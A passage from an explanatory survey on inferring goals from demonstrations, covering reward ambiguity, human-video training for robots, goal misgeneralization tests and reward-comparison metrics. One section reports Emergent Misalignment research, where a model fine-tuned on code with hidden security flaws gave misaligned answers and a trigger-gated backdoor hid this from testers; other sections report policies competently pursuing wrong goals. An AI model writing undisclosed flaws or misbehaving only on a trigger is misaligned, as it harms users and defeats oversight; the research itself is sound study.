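In the doors example, assume that every reward lies between −1 and 1 and that the machine has seen only the original building. Every reward that fits the recordings makes door b better by 1 there, so the machine can choose it without risk. After the swap, some of those rewards make door b better by 3 and others make door a better by 3. Committing to either door risks a loss of 3, while tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1.5. Lazzati and Metelli use this smallest possible worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the data are for a given job. By this measure, the same recordings score 0 for the original building and 1.5 for the swapped one.

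A high score means engineers need more evidence before they let the machine act. However, Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm only compares two given policies. Their framework includes planning under new dynamics, but they describe that problem elsewhere as generally hard to compute.

In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli argue that preparing for the worst case can also be too cautious, so they average over the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Because a policy's total reward is a sum of individual rewards, the policy with the best average result is the best policy for the average reward, which makes planning easier.

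The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each reward. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward with values between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before the person has done anything. They derive weightings that avoid this bias, along with formulas for the average reward. A neutral weighting can still leave a machine with no reason to choose between options. With equal weights in the swapped-doors example, the average reward is the same for both doors, because a liking for door b and a liking for the street explain the old trips equally well.

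## Carrying a skill from people to robots, and to new rooms, objects and tasks

The doors and corridors above change what an action does, but the person and the machine still have the same actions available. A robot that learns from people usually has different actions available from theirs. A gripper with two flat jaws can't perform a five-fingered grasp, however well the robot has inferred the purpose of the grasp. Roboticists call this the embodiment gap, and there are usually several other differences at the same time when a robot tries to repeat a person's work.

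| What changes | When a robot takes over the egg packing |
| --- | --- |
| body | two jaws instead of five fingers, and an arm that bends in other places |
| viewpoint | cameras on a stand and on the robot's wrists instead of on the packer's forehead |
| timing | the robot takes longer over each egg and pauses at other moments |
| scene | a different kitchen, table and light |
| objects | bigger eggs, or a plastic carton |
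| task | the robot has practised packing eggs, but the person sorts them by colour |

Success with one of these differences is little evidence of success with the others. A robot may work well in an unfamiliar kitchen without having learned that the colours matter to the task.

### Describing hands and grippers in the same way

Engineers can close part of the gap by choosing what to record. The angles of a person's elbow and shoulder are of little use to a robot arm with different joints, but a hand and a gripper both move through space and turn. Kareer and colleagues therefore describe each robot arm by where its gripper goes next and how it turns, relative to where it is now. Software locates 17 points on each of the person's hands and computes an equivalent position and orientation from the palm, middle finger and ring finger. The movement of the head camera stands in for the movement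 of the robot's wheeled base.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, write the movement of a wrist as

Δp(t) = Rᵀ(p(t) − p(0)),

where p(t) is the wrist's position after t steps and R is the orientation of the camera at the start. The subtraction removes the starting position, and multiplying by Rᵀ expresses the direction as the camera sees it. If a person's wrist moves from 40 to 45 centimetres in front of the head camera, and a robot's wrist moves from 20 to 25 centimetres in front of its own, both movements become "5 centimetres forward", whichever way the two kitchens face.

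The fingers are harder. Kareer and colleagues don't estimate how far a human hand is open, so their robot has to learn when to close its gripper from robot recordings alone. Yuan and colleagues, whose robots have fingers, record the position and orientation of all five fingertips relative to the wrist. Each wrist and fingertip takes nine numbers, so two hands take 108.

*EgoLAP* (Zha, Grover and colleagues, 2026) instead turns each second of motion into a phrase such as "move forward 5 cm", rounded to whole centimetres and multiples of five degrees. A vision-language model learns to predict these phrases for both people and robots. For some recordings, it also learns to predict a short physical reason for the motion, such as that kneading requires the palms to press the dough against the bowl. A separate network then produces the robot's movements, without generating any text while the robot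 works.

On a two-armed robot whose layout differed from every robot in the training data, this method reached 80.1% average progress on five tasks, 44.9 percentage points more than the best alternative description of movement. Progress gives partial credit, so 80.1% is not a success rate, and each task had only 10 to 12 trials. Rounding to whole centimetres discards most of what distinguishes a hand from a gripper, but the result suggests that the robot can do much of the work without that information.

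### Fourteen hours of human video

Kareer and colleagues tested whether people can teach a robot something that its own recordings lack. They chose four tasks for which the robot data covered something similar, and people recorded the missing part: an unfamiliar kitchen, an unfamiliar bedroom, new kinds of objects, or a new rule. The researchers then trained the π0.5 model further on an equal mix of the human video and the most similar robot data. They treated a human hand as if it belonged to one more kind of robot, with no special step for matching humans to robots.

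| Task | Human video | Shown only by people | Robot data only | With human video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put three bottles on a spice rack | 3 hours | the kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a necklace and hair clip on a dresser | 3 hours | the bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clear nine items from a table | 3 hours | the new objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sort twelve eggs into two cartons | 5 hours | sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

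The first two rows show how often the robot completed the whole task, the third shows the share of items it put in the right bin, and the last shows how accurately it sorted eggs. Placing eggs in the cartons at random would give about 50% accuracy, so at 57% the robot trained without the human video was hardly sorting them at all, though it packed them competently. Adding the human video took it a little over halfway from chance to perfect sorting.

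Each experiment had 20 to 40 trials, so the size of the gains is uncertain. If each dresser score comes from 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the 25-point gain runs from −4 to 54 points. With 40 trials, it runs from about 4 to 46. The 39-point gain on the spice rack is clearer, because its interval stays above zero even with 20 trials.

The recordings were also better suited to robots than most video of people at work. The people repeated the same task, as robot operators do, and kept their hands in view of the head camera. They also wore small wrist cameras to match those on the robot. These improved the results for the dresser and the table but made little difference to the other two tasks.

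For the eggs and the dresser, similar amounts of human data and data from the robot itself produced similar scores. For clearing the table, the robot's own data was much better. The researchers also collected 400 demonstrations of that task on a different make of robot arm. These improved on the starting model about as much as the human video did, but neither matched data from the right robot, so human video seems to be roughly as useful to a model like this as data from an unfamiliar robot.

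### Why earlier robot training matters

The same human video did not help a model with too little robot training. Kareer and colleagues repeated the four tests with six starting models. The first had no robot training. The next four were trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available combinations of scenes and tasks on the target robots, and the last was also trained on data from many other kinds of robot. From each starting model, they trained one model with the human video and one without.

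Adding human video did not help with no robot training or only 25%, but it gave large gains at 75% and 100%. Data from other robots increased those gains further. On the dresser task, human video gave no gain up to the 50% starting point and may have done harm.

More varied earlier training seems to have made the robot better at learning from people, beyond the general improvement it brings to most tasks. In the egg-sorting task, the score without human video soon stopped improving as the earlier training became more varied, which makes sense because no robot recording showed any sorting. With human video, the score kept rising.

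The researchers describe this as an ability that emerges past a critical threshold. Six starting points with 20 to 40 trials each are too few to locate such a threshold, or to distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual rise that is hard to see at first.

To look for an explanation, the researchers took the numbers that the network computes internally from human and robot recordings of the same task and plotted them with t-SNE, a technique that places similar items near each other on a flat map. Without earlier robot training, human and robot recordings formed separate groups. As that training became more varied, the groups overlapped more and scores improved. This fits the idea that varied training leads the network to represent "a hand reaching for an egg" in the same way for any hand. However, the researchers didn't change the overlap on its own, so they haven't shown that it causes the improvement.

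EgoStudy gives a reason for doubt. Yuan and colleagues measured the separation directly, as

R = (distance between the average human and average robot representation) / (spread within each group).

If the averages are 6 units apart and the spread is 2, R is 3 and the groups hardly mix. At an R of 0.5, they would overlap heavily. In a vision-language-action model, R fell as the researchers added human video. They also trained a world-action model (WAM), a network that predicts future video and robot movements together. Its R did not fall consistently, but its predictions of robot movement also improved with more human video. So a network can apparently learn from people while keeping human and robot recordings apart. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the WAM has to retain information about what each kind of hand looks like because it must generate that hand in the predicted video.

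### Following a single video

People can learn where the spices go from much less than three hours of recordings. Roboticists have wanted to teach robots from a single performance since the Kuniyoshi group's block-assembly system of 1994. *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a world-action model that does this without further training. A person records the task once, and the robot uses the video as an instruction.

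One obstacle is that a robot may divide its time between the steps of a task differently from a person. Suppose a video has three frames, showing a person reach for an egg, grasp it and place it in the carton. The robot's recording has six frames, with three for reaching, one for grasping and two for placing. If we match frames by their relative position in each recording, the person's grasp corresponds to the robot's third and fourth frames, but in the third the robot is still reaching.

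HOST's training matches the recordings by progress instead. A network learns a cost c(i, j), which is low when frame i of the video and frame j of the robot recording show the same stage. A program then finds the cheapest way through both recordings that never goes backwards:

C(i, j) = c(i, j) + the smallest of C(i−1, j−1), C(i−1, j) and C(i, j−1).

C(i, j) is the total cost of the best matching up to that pair of frames, and the three options correspond to advancing both recordings, only the video, or only the robot. HOST uses a smooth version of "smallest" so that the network can learn from it. The network learns the stages without labels, partly by matching a frame to the other recording and back again, with a penalty if the match doesn't return to the starting frame. On frames that people had annotated, this matching was off by an average of 0.6% of the task, compared with 7.9% for matching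 by time.

The matching determines what the robot learns to predict. When the robot is still reaching, in its second frame, the person's next frame shows the grasp, so the training target is the robot's own grasp in frame four rather than its next frame. If the target were always a fixed time ahead, the network could often predict it by extending the current movement and ignoring the video.

Once trained, HOST makes three predictions in a fixed order. It estimates its progress p through the video, then generates images v of what its own cameras should see next, and finally produces the actions a that would bring those images about:

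P(p, v, a | video, present) = P(p | video, present) · P(v | p, video, present) · P(a | p, v, video, present)

The last step resembles an inverse dynamics model, except that the later image is generated rather than observed. The middle step closes much of the embodiment gap by replacing a picture of a human hand in someone's kitchen with a picture of a gripper on the robot's own table. The robot then carries out 32 steps and starts again.

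### Sixty-two per cent, and what it took

Chen and colleagues tested HOST on 50 tasks that needed skills missing from its training data, with one human video and 20 trials per task. HOST succeeded 62% of the time on average on the subset of tasks where they also tested other methods.

The paper reports that HOST beat the best competing method given the same video by 43 percentage points, and the best one given only a written instruction by 45 points. Those two methods succeeded about 19% and 17% of the time, respectively. The team built its own version of one of the two competing video-guided methods because the original code wasn't public.

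The closest competitor, a model trained further on 50 remote-controlled demonstrations of each new task, reached 56%. With 20 trials per task, a six-point gap is statistically clear only if the average covers about 26 tasks or more, so the safer conclusion is that one video did about as well as 50 demonstrations. Collecting the demonstrations and training on them took at least four hours per task, compared with an average of 29 seconds for the video.

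The 29 seconds come after extensive training. HOST first learned from 193,462 robot recordings of 229 tasks, using one robot's performance as the instruction for another. It then learned from 5,847 human videos, each paired with robot recordings of the same task. A version without the first stage did poorly. HOST thus learns a new task from one video after training on a great many others, which agrees with the finding of Kareer and colleagues that a robot needs its own varied experience before it can learn much from people.

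The team removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. A version that received the whole video at once succeeded 21% of the time. Showing it only a section chosen by elapsed time raised this to 29%, and choosing the section by progress raised it to 45%. The full system, which also matched the training targets to the video, reached 62%. A second set of tests kept the matched targets but varied what the system predicted. Predicting actions directly from the video gave 34%, estimating progress first gave 43%, and predicting images alongside the actions gave 55%. Making the actions depend on the predicted images added the last seven points.

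HOST also keeps its old skills, because learning a new task doesn't change the network. By contrast, the best of the models retrained on 50 demonstrations of a new task kept only 43% of its earlier performance on seven familiar tasks.

All of the tests used one pair of arms with two-jawed grippers, guided by video that records no forces.

### What more human video improves

HOST and the model of Kareer and colleagues differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show how much an extra hour of human video helps. Yuan and colleagues designed EgoStudy to measure this. They kept the robot data fixed and trained models on 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of about 1,850 hours of human video, selected from roughly 18,000 hours. Human video always made up three quarters of the training examples, so a model trained on 1% of the video saw the same 18 hours or so repeatedly. The experiment therefore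 compares varied video with repeated video.

Increasing the amount of video from 1% to 100% made the models better at predicting where a robot's wrist would go. On recordings from a real two-handed robot, the mean squared error fell by 20.2% for the vision-language-action model and 18.8% for the world-action model. On a simulated robot, it fell by 14.6% and 9.6%. Because these errors are squared, the percentages overstate the improvement in distance, where the typical error fell by between 5% and 11%.

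Predictions of how the wrist turns and where the fingertips go did not consistently improve. Yuan and colleagues offer two explanations. Software that tracks hands on video makes small errors, which matter little when a wrist travels 20 centimetres but can obscure the smaller movements of a fingertip. Human and robot fingers also need different adjustments to keep hold of the same object. Better tracking would fix the first problem but not the second.

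Both kinds of model predicted wrist movement better after training on clips that each contained one complete action than after training on uncut recordings. Detailed captions worked better than two-word captions containing a verb and an object. A caption such as "pack egg" would leave out the colour and the carton, which are essential to the sorting task. Models that learned from a single collection of human video had 2.8 to 5.7 times the error of models that learned from a similar amount of mixed video. The paper notes that this last comparison also reflects differences in robot supervision, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

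### Are the gains in success real?

Better predictions are useful only if they help the robot succeed more often. The researchers gave the models further training on a simulated robot and tested them on 24 tasks, with ten trials per task. Using all of the human video instead of 1% raised the vision-language-action model's success rate from 38.3% to 43.8% (from 92 to 105 successes in 240 trials) and the world-action model's from 39.6% to 45.4% (from 95 to 109).

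The standard error of the difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, with n trials each is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

For the first model, the standard error is √[(0.236 + 0.246)/240], or about 4.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 14.2. For the second model, it runs from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 14.7. If the extra video made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about one time in five.

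Together, the two models give somewhat stronger evidence. Their average gain is 5.6 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 11.9. The improvement is probably real but small, though the tests don't rule out the possibility that there is none. The researchers would need about 1,300 trials for each version of a model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5.4 points.

This calculation treats all the trials as equally difficult. Since every model attempted the same 24 tasks, the true intervals are probably a little narrower. But the formula doesn't include how much a model's score could shift if it were trained again from a different random start. The falling prediction errors independently support a gain, at least for wrist movements.

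### Practice after watching

A robot that learns from video roughly where to move its hands may have to learn the rest by trying. *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses human video to prepare the robot for this practice. It trains three models on the video: a policy, a model that predicts what an action will do to the scene, and a model that estimates how close the scene is to success. The robot then attempts the task. When it fails in a way it could have recovered from, the program proposes several corrections, predicts the result of each, and adds the most promising one to the training data.

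Across seven real tasks on two robots, this raised the average success rate from 40% to 81% without human help. On five of the tasks, the method reached 85.3%. The best of six alternatives reached 76.0%, but the researchers had left out its human corrections to make the comparison fair. These figures combine the benefits of watching people and of practice, so they don't show how much each contributed.

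How much the robot gains from practice depends on how accurately it estimates success. If the model that scores its progress rewards a full carton regardless of egg colour, the robot will learn to fill cartons quickly but not to sort the eggs.

### What companies claim

In August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, a world-action model that it says it pretrained on more than a million hours of egocentric video. The company calls this the "first true scaling law in robotics powered entirely by human data". According to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, Dyna trained the model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours of video and reports overall scores of 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% on 14 tasks. Those scores came after further training on robot data, so only the first stage of training relied entirely on human data. Dyna also reports that in tests on 39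 tasks, before the model had seen any robot data, every score rose as the amount of video grew.

Scores on the 14 tasks rise by an average of 11 points for each tenfold increase in video. All the human video in EgoStudy would be near the bottom of that range. But the average is a poor guide to any one task. Dyna reports that with up to 100,000 hours of video, the robot never managed to turn a key in a lockbox, but with a million hours it succeeded 90% of the time. If this result is correct, small studies could miss skills that appear only with far more data. However, Dyna was measuring its own product, and independent researchers would need to repeat the measurements.

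NVIDIA says that its GR00T models for humanoid robots learn from internet-scale human video, teleoperation and other sources. This doesn't show what the human video contributed to the robots' abilities.

### Movement, scene and rule

The egg-sorting robot already knew how to pick up an egg and put it in a carton. It learned only a rule from people, so that test is weak evidence that a robot can learn new movements by watching. HOST provides better evidence because its tasks needed skills that its training data lacked, though the new movements were still ones that two-jawed grippers could make. For robot hands with fingers, EgoStudy found no reliable benefit from watching people.

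Kareer and colleagues tested their robot in a kitchen and a bedroom that were new to it, but people had recorded demonstrations in both rooms. The results show that a person with a camera can collect useful data in a home in place of a robot, but not that the robot will then work in a home where no one has recorded demonstrations. HOST's team tested a change of place more directly, by giving the robot a different scene from its usual one. Its success rate fell by 6 percentage points from 62%. The rate fell by 4 points with different objects, 1 with different lighting, and 9 when a person moved an object while the robot was working.

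A robot can also fail to follow a rule when only the part that decides what to do, or only the part that does it, has learned from people. On the spice and dresser tasks, Kareer and colleagues trained subtask prediction and movement prediction separately, each with or without human video. When only subtask prediction used human video, the robot correctly predicted that the necklace should go in the jewellery box but sometimes put it in the organiser. When only movement prediction used human video, the robot kept predicting that it should pick up a spice bottle long after it had done so. The robot did best when both were trained with human video.

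The egg-sorting score rewarded white eggs in the left carton and brown eggs in the right one, so it doesn't show what the robot would do if someone swapped the cartons.

HOST could also apply the wrong rule when it reuses an old video. It stores each video with the written instruction and a picture of the starting scene, and picks the closest match when a similar request arrives. Chen and colleagues warn that this may fail as the collection grows and tasks differ only slightly. If two cafés want eggs packed in opposite ways, but the table is the same and the requests are worded almost identically, the robot could accurately copy the video meant for the other café.

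## Testing whether the intended goal was learned

As long as the coffee stays at the right-hand end of the corridor, a machine whose goal is to fetch coffee takes the same steps as one whose goal is to walk right. Each step is equally likely under both goals, so even a thousand successful trips don't change the odds between them. Held-out trips can't distinguish the goals either, because the coffee is on the right in those too, so the tester has to move it.

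### Moving one thing at a time

A tester can start by listing everything that coincides with the goal in the demonstrations. The coffee is on the right, at position +3, next to a wall, and at the opposite end from the tea. The tester then separates these from the coffee one at a time. Removing the tea and moving the coffee to −3 is a better first test than swapping the drinks, because a machine that avoids tea would also turn left after a swap. If the machine still goes right when the tea is gone, the tester can lengthen the corridor to find out whether it stops at +3, stops at the new wall, or tries to keep going.

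The score should keep competence and goal apart. Suppose four machines have fetched the coffee every time in the original corridor. The tester removes the tea, moves the coffee to −3, and gives each machine 100 trials from position 0, counting an arrival only if it takes three steps, the fewest possible. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Machine | Reached the coffee | Reached the right-hand end | Neither | Competence | Goal |
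| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| goes to the coffee | 98 | 0 | 2 | 98% | 100% |
| walks right | 0 | 98 | 2 | 98% | 0% |
| stands still when the scene changes | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | unknown |
| wanders at random when the scene changes | 12 | 13 | 75 | 25% | unknown |

Competence is the share of trials that end at either end of the corridor, and the goal score is the share of those trials that end at the coffee. An ordinary success rate would be zero for both the second and third machines, although one failed to move and the other moved capably to the wrong place. The fourth machine's 25% competence is what chance alone produces (½³ + ½³), so reaching the coffee 12 times doesn't show that coffee was its goal.

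The number of trials matters too. A machine that goes the right way in all 20 trials could still go the wrong way up to 14% of the time, at the 95% confidence level.

### The brake light

A cloned policy can do well on recordings held back for testing even if it has learned the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on.

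Suppose a drive lasts 1,000 steps, the driver brakes during ten steps in a row, and the light at each step shows whether the driver braked at the step before. The rule "brake if the light is on" makes two mistakes, one when the braking starts and one just after it ends, so it is right 99.8% of the time. But when the network drives, nobody presses the brake first, so the light never comes on and the car never brakes. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the mistake in terms of a hidden common cause. The hazard on the road makes the driver brake and, through the braking, turns on the light.

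The brake light was only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also ran experiments in which a clone could see the demonstrator's previous action, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen in the video game Pong. With this information, the Pong clone predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. They also cite driving tests by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A clone that could see its own recent path predicted the held-out recordings better than one that couldn't, but collided about twice as often (6.5 against 3.4, with wide variation).

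Their remedy is to train one network that can act while ignoring any chosen subset of its inputs, which gives 2ⁿ possible policies for n inputs. They then let some of these policies act and see which inputs the more successful policies use, or ask the demonstrator about the situations where the policies disagree most. On two simulated control tasks, letting the policies act identified the right inputs within tens of attempts. Asking the demonstrator did not work in the Atari games. The method also needs inputs that can be switched off separately, so a camera image must first be converted into such inputs.

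### The coin at the end of the level

In goal misgeneralization, a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The best-known example did not use human demonstrations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network by trial and error to play CoinRun, a game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The reward function was exactly what the researchers intended, 10 points for the coin and nothing else, but during training they always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the character generally ran past it to the end.

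The researchers scored failures where the character died or got stuck separately from those where it reached the end without touching the coin. They also worked out how often a character that couldn't see the coin would touch it by accident. The trained network touched it slightly more often than that, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour.

A character that runs to the end could have any of several goals, such as reaching the final wall. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the character ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just in front of the wall. Inspecting that part would have suggested that the goal was to reach the wall, even though the character's behaviour didn't show this.

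For a small grid, they also used a calculation to distinguish the two failures, comparing how well a path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits an arbitrary rule for moving. The calculated probability of pursuing a goal was above 99.9% for a program that went to the goal's old location and 7% for one that had memorised a single path. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for a large network and a long list of goals.

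Putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the network to find it anywhere. But the amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze where the network had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a fairly large region before the network stopped relying on its location.

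### Robots that do the old task

Most current tests of robot policies are based on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that LIBERO's test tasks are just its training tasks with barely visible changes to the starting positions. When they made larger changes, models that had scored above 90% scored zero in some conditions. One model still reached for a bottle of salad dressing after the researchers had removed it from the scene.

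Some of the LIBERO-PRO results need correcting, however. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) report in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that the released code gave robots the original instruction but scored them on the changed one. This error affects tests that change the wording or the task, but not those that move objects. The researchers fixed it and tested π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7. The results below are averaged over four groups of tasks.

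| Change | Do the old movements still work? | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | yes | 96.3% | 93.1% |
| instruction reworded | yes | 95.6% | 92.2% |
| objects look different | usually | 87.0% | 77.4% |
| objects trade places | no | 27.1% | 0.9% |
| different task requested | no | 25.6% | 20.2% |

A robot can pass the tests in the first three rows by repeating its old movements, as in the corridor with the coffee still on the right. Only the last two rows require it to do something else. The tasks with low scores are possible. On one group of changed tasks, a simple program that knew where everything was succeeded in 90 of 100 trials, while π0.5 scored 11%.

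*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) covers more kinds of change, including camera angle, lighting, background and the robot's starting pose. OpenVLA scored 15.6% on it, and a later version, OpenVLA-OFT, scored 69.6%. Newer models have done better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a drop from 96.75% on LIBERO to 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus for one model, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a drop from 98.2% to 87.8% for another. Both models score lower with new camera angles, at 65.7% and 60.9%. This is useful progress towards robots that can cope with a moved camera, but the scores are little evidence of whether a robot learned the intended goal, since in most of these tests it still has to do the task it practised.

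To find out what robots do when they fail, Chen and colleagues changed the scene or the instruction and watched 381 trials. In 69% of them, π0.5 followed a familiar behaviour, usually the original task and sometimes another task from training. It did what the change required, or nearly did, in 27%, and its behaviour broke down in only 4%. A second person labelled 117 of the trials and mostly agreed with the first set of labels.

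In nine trials, the researchers swapped the requested object with another one and then shifted that other object by 10 centimetres. Every time, the arm adjusted its reach and neatly picked up the wrong object, so these failures also weren't blind repetition. They match the second row of the corridor table, where the system is still competent but has the wrong target.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, kept the scenes unchanged but asked robots to do a different task that was possible in them. π0.5 completed the new task 13.2% of the time and the old one 60.9% of the time. OpenVLA-OFT completed them 0.4% and 78.6% of the time. In one group of tasks, removing the object that π0.5 had been trained to pick up raised its success on the new task from 24.4% to 54.4%, so it could often do the new task once the old one was no longer available.

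Fang and colleagues conclude that vision overrides language. Without any instruction, π0.5 still completed 51.7% of the standard LIBERO tasks. Chen and colleagues partly disagree, because in their trials a new instruction often made the robot switch to the wrong familiar task, so it wasn't ignoring the words. The training data may explain both results. In three of the four groups of tasks, the scene is usually enough to identify the task. In the fourth, all the tasks share one scene and only the instruction differs, and π0.5 completed 10.2% of those tasks without an instruction. The robots seem to use whichever cue was enough to identify the task in training.

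### Collecting data that separates the cues

Such cues are common in robot data because each laboratory films its own tasks with its own cameras. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, calculate how much the camera angle reveals about the task when two equally large collections have no angles or tasks in common:

shared information = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of angles and of tasks within each collection, measured as entropy in bits. If each collection has one angle and one task, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the angle gives the task away completely. With four equally common angles and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and the result falls to one third.

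One test used a real robot arm that had learned to handle one object seen from one camera and a second object seen from another. When asked for an object from the other camera's angle, the arm succeeded 20% of the time, and its tendency to do the wrong task scored 0.6. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, raised success to 75% and reduced the tendency to do the wrong task to 0, although nobody had filmed the first two objects from the missing angles.

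More variety can also make generalization worse. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten by giving every task its own angle. The angle then identified the task perfectly, and success on new combinations of task and angle fell to zero.

Chen and colleagues instead vary the scene while keeping the instruction the same, so that the words alone no longer determine the movement. They trained a real robot arm on 400 demonstrations in each condition and tested it with objects in new positions. With all the demonstrations in one layout, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. With the demonstrations spread over four layouts, it succeeded in 30. It succeeded in 35 when each training update also included matching demonstrations from different layouts. In simulation, collecting more of the same data did not have this effect. Even when training used all of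 the original demonstrations instead of a quarter of them, every test with swapped objects or new tasks scored at least 34 points below the familiar tasks.

The robot must be able to see the difference between the scenes. In an early attempt, the researchers mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but looked much the same on camera. Success on familiar tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The method also corrects mistakes only about features that vary in the new data. Every instruction in one group of tasks mentioned a bowl, and the retrained robot still picked up the bowl when the researchers asked for a different object.

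Fang and colleagues offer a remedy that needs no new demonstrations. They compare the movement a policy predicts with the instruction, a₁, and without it, a₀, and exaggerate the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀).

If the arm would move 5 centimetres right without the instruction and 2 centimetres right with it, setting ω to 2 gives 5 + 2 × (2 − 5) = −1, so the arm moves 1 centimetre left. The best version, which used a separately trained model for a₀, raised π0.5's success on the requested tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut completion of the old tasks from 60.9% to 36.2%. Measuring only success on the requested tasks would have missed most of the method's effect, which was to stop the robot from doing the old tasks.

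### A language model trained on insecure code

Training examples can also teach a language model behaviour that its trainers did not ask for. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave none. They also trained a control model on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for the flaws for a computer security class. That model gave almost no misaligned answers.

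The code came from an earlier dataset that researchers had generated with Anthropic's model Claude, so there was no malicious programmer whose intention the first model could have inferred and adopted. Any intention it did infer belongs to the kind of assistant that the examples imply.

With that adjustment, the results fit goal inference well. Suppose a malicious assistant would hide a flaw in half of its answers to ordinary requests, and a helpful assistant would do so in 1%. Each answer with a hidden flaw then favours "malicious" by 50 to 1. If the user asks for flawed code for a class, both assistants would provide it about equally often, so the example favours neither.

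But a simpler account predicts the same thing. Training changes a model more when the model gives the text a low probability. An answer with a probability of 1% has a training loss of −log 0.01, or about 4.6, while one with a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1. Mentioning the class makes the flawed code more probable, so the model may change less, regardless of what it infers about anyone's motives.

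Inoculation prompting helps compare the two accounts. During training, an instruction asks for the unwanted trait, and the instruction is removed when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, also from 2025, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts said that the model always speaks Spanish, it learned to use capitals but kept answering in English. The prompt had separated two features that appeared together in every example. Similar prompts, including some that told the model it was malicious, also reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

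A prompt that states a bad intention can also protect the model, so protection doesn't require an innocent reason for the code. This favours the account based on surprise, which Tan and colleagues also suggest. It doesn't rule out inference, since a model could conclude that it should be malicious only when told to be. Assuming that the model inferred an intention is a good way to predict which examples will spread to other behaviour, but these experiments don't establish that this happens inside the model.

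A tester has to consider the conditions under which a model learned a behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger, and it gave misaligned answers only when that trigger was present. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have found almost nothing wrong.

### Comparing two reward functions

If a machine has learned an explicit reward function and the true one is known, as in a simulation, a tester can compare the two directly. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other is a bad way to do it. Suppose three reward functions value a dry route and a wet route as follows:

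| Reward function | Dry route | Wet route | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10.1 | 10.0 | dry |
| B | 10.0 | 10.1 | wet |
| C | 5 | −5 | dry |

A and B differ by only 0.1 on each route but recommend opposite choices. A and C look very different but always agree.

The STARC metrics, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, remove the differences that don't affect behaviour before measuring the rest. They come from work by Skalse and colleagues in 2024, and Skalse and Abate use them for the distances in their results on transfer and wrong models. One version first replaces each reward with

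c(s, a) = the average over next states s′ of [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where V(s) is the expected total reward from state s for someone who acts at random. This removes potential shaping, and it also merges rewards that differ only in how they divide the same average among the possible next states. The next step divides all the values by their overall length, the square root of the sum of their squares, because doubling every reward changes no choices. The distance is half the length of the difference between the two results, so it runs from 0 to 1.

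For the two routes, the first step just subtracts the average. A becomes (0.05, −0.05), B becomes (−0.05, 0.05) and C becomes (5, −5). After the division, A and C are both (0.71, −0.71), while B is (−0.71, 0.71). The distance between A and C is therefore 0, and the distance between A and B is 1, the maximum.

The calculation depends on the dynamics, because they determine V and the average over next states. In the building with the stiff door, the distance between the true reward and the altered one, which gives 10 extra points for the door to the courtyard, is 0. After the builder swaps where the doors lead, the distance between the same two sets of numbers is 1. A tester who measures the distance only in the building where the demonstrations took place would give the altered reward a perfect score.

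## Acting on an uncertain guess about what a person wants

Good tests catch some wrong goals before a machine goes to work, but a machine that helps somebody new still has only a probability for each thing they might want. It can act on its best guess, ask, or leave the matter to the person. The best choice depends on the cost of a mistake as well as on the probabilities. Suppose fetching coffee is worth +1 if the person wants coffee and −5 if they don't. Asking costs 0.2 for the interruption and then gets them the right drink, and doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that they want coffee, then

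value of fetching coffee = p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5,

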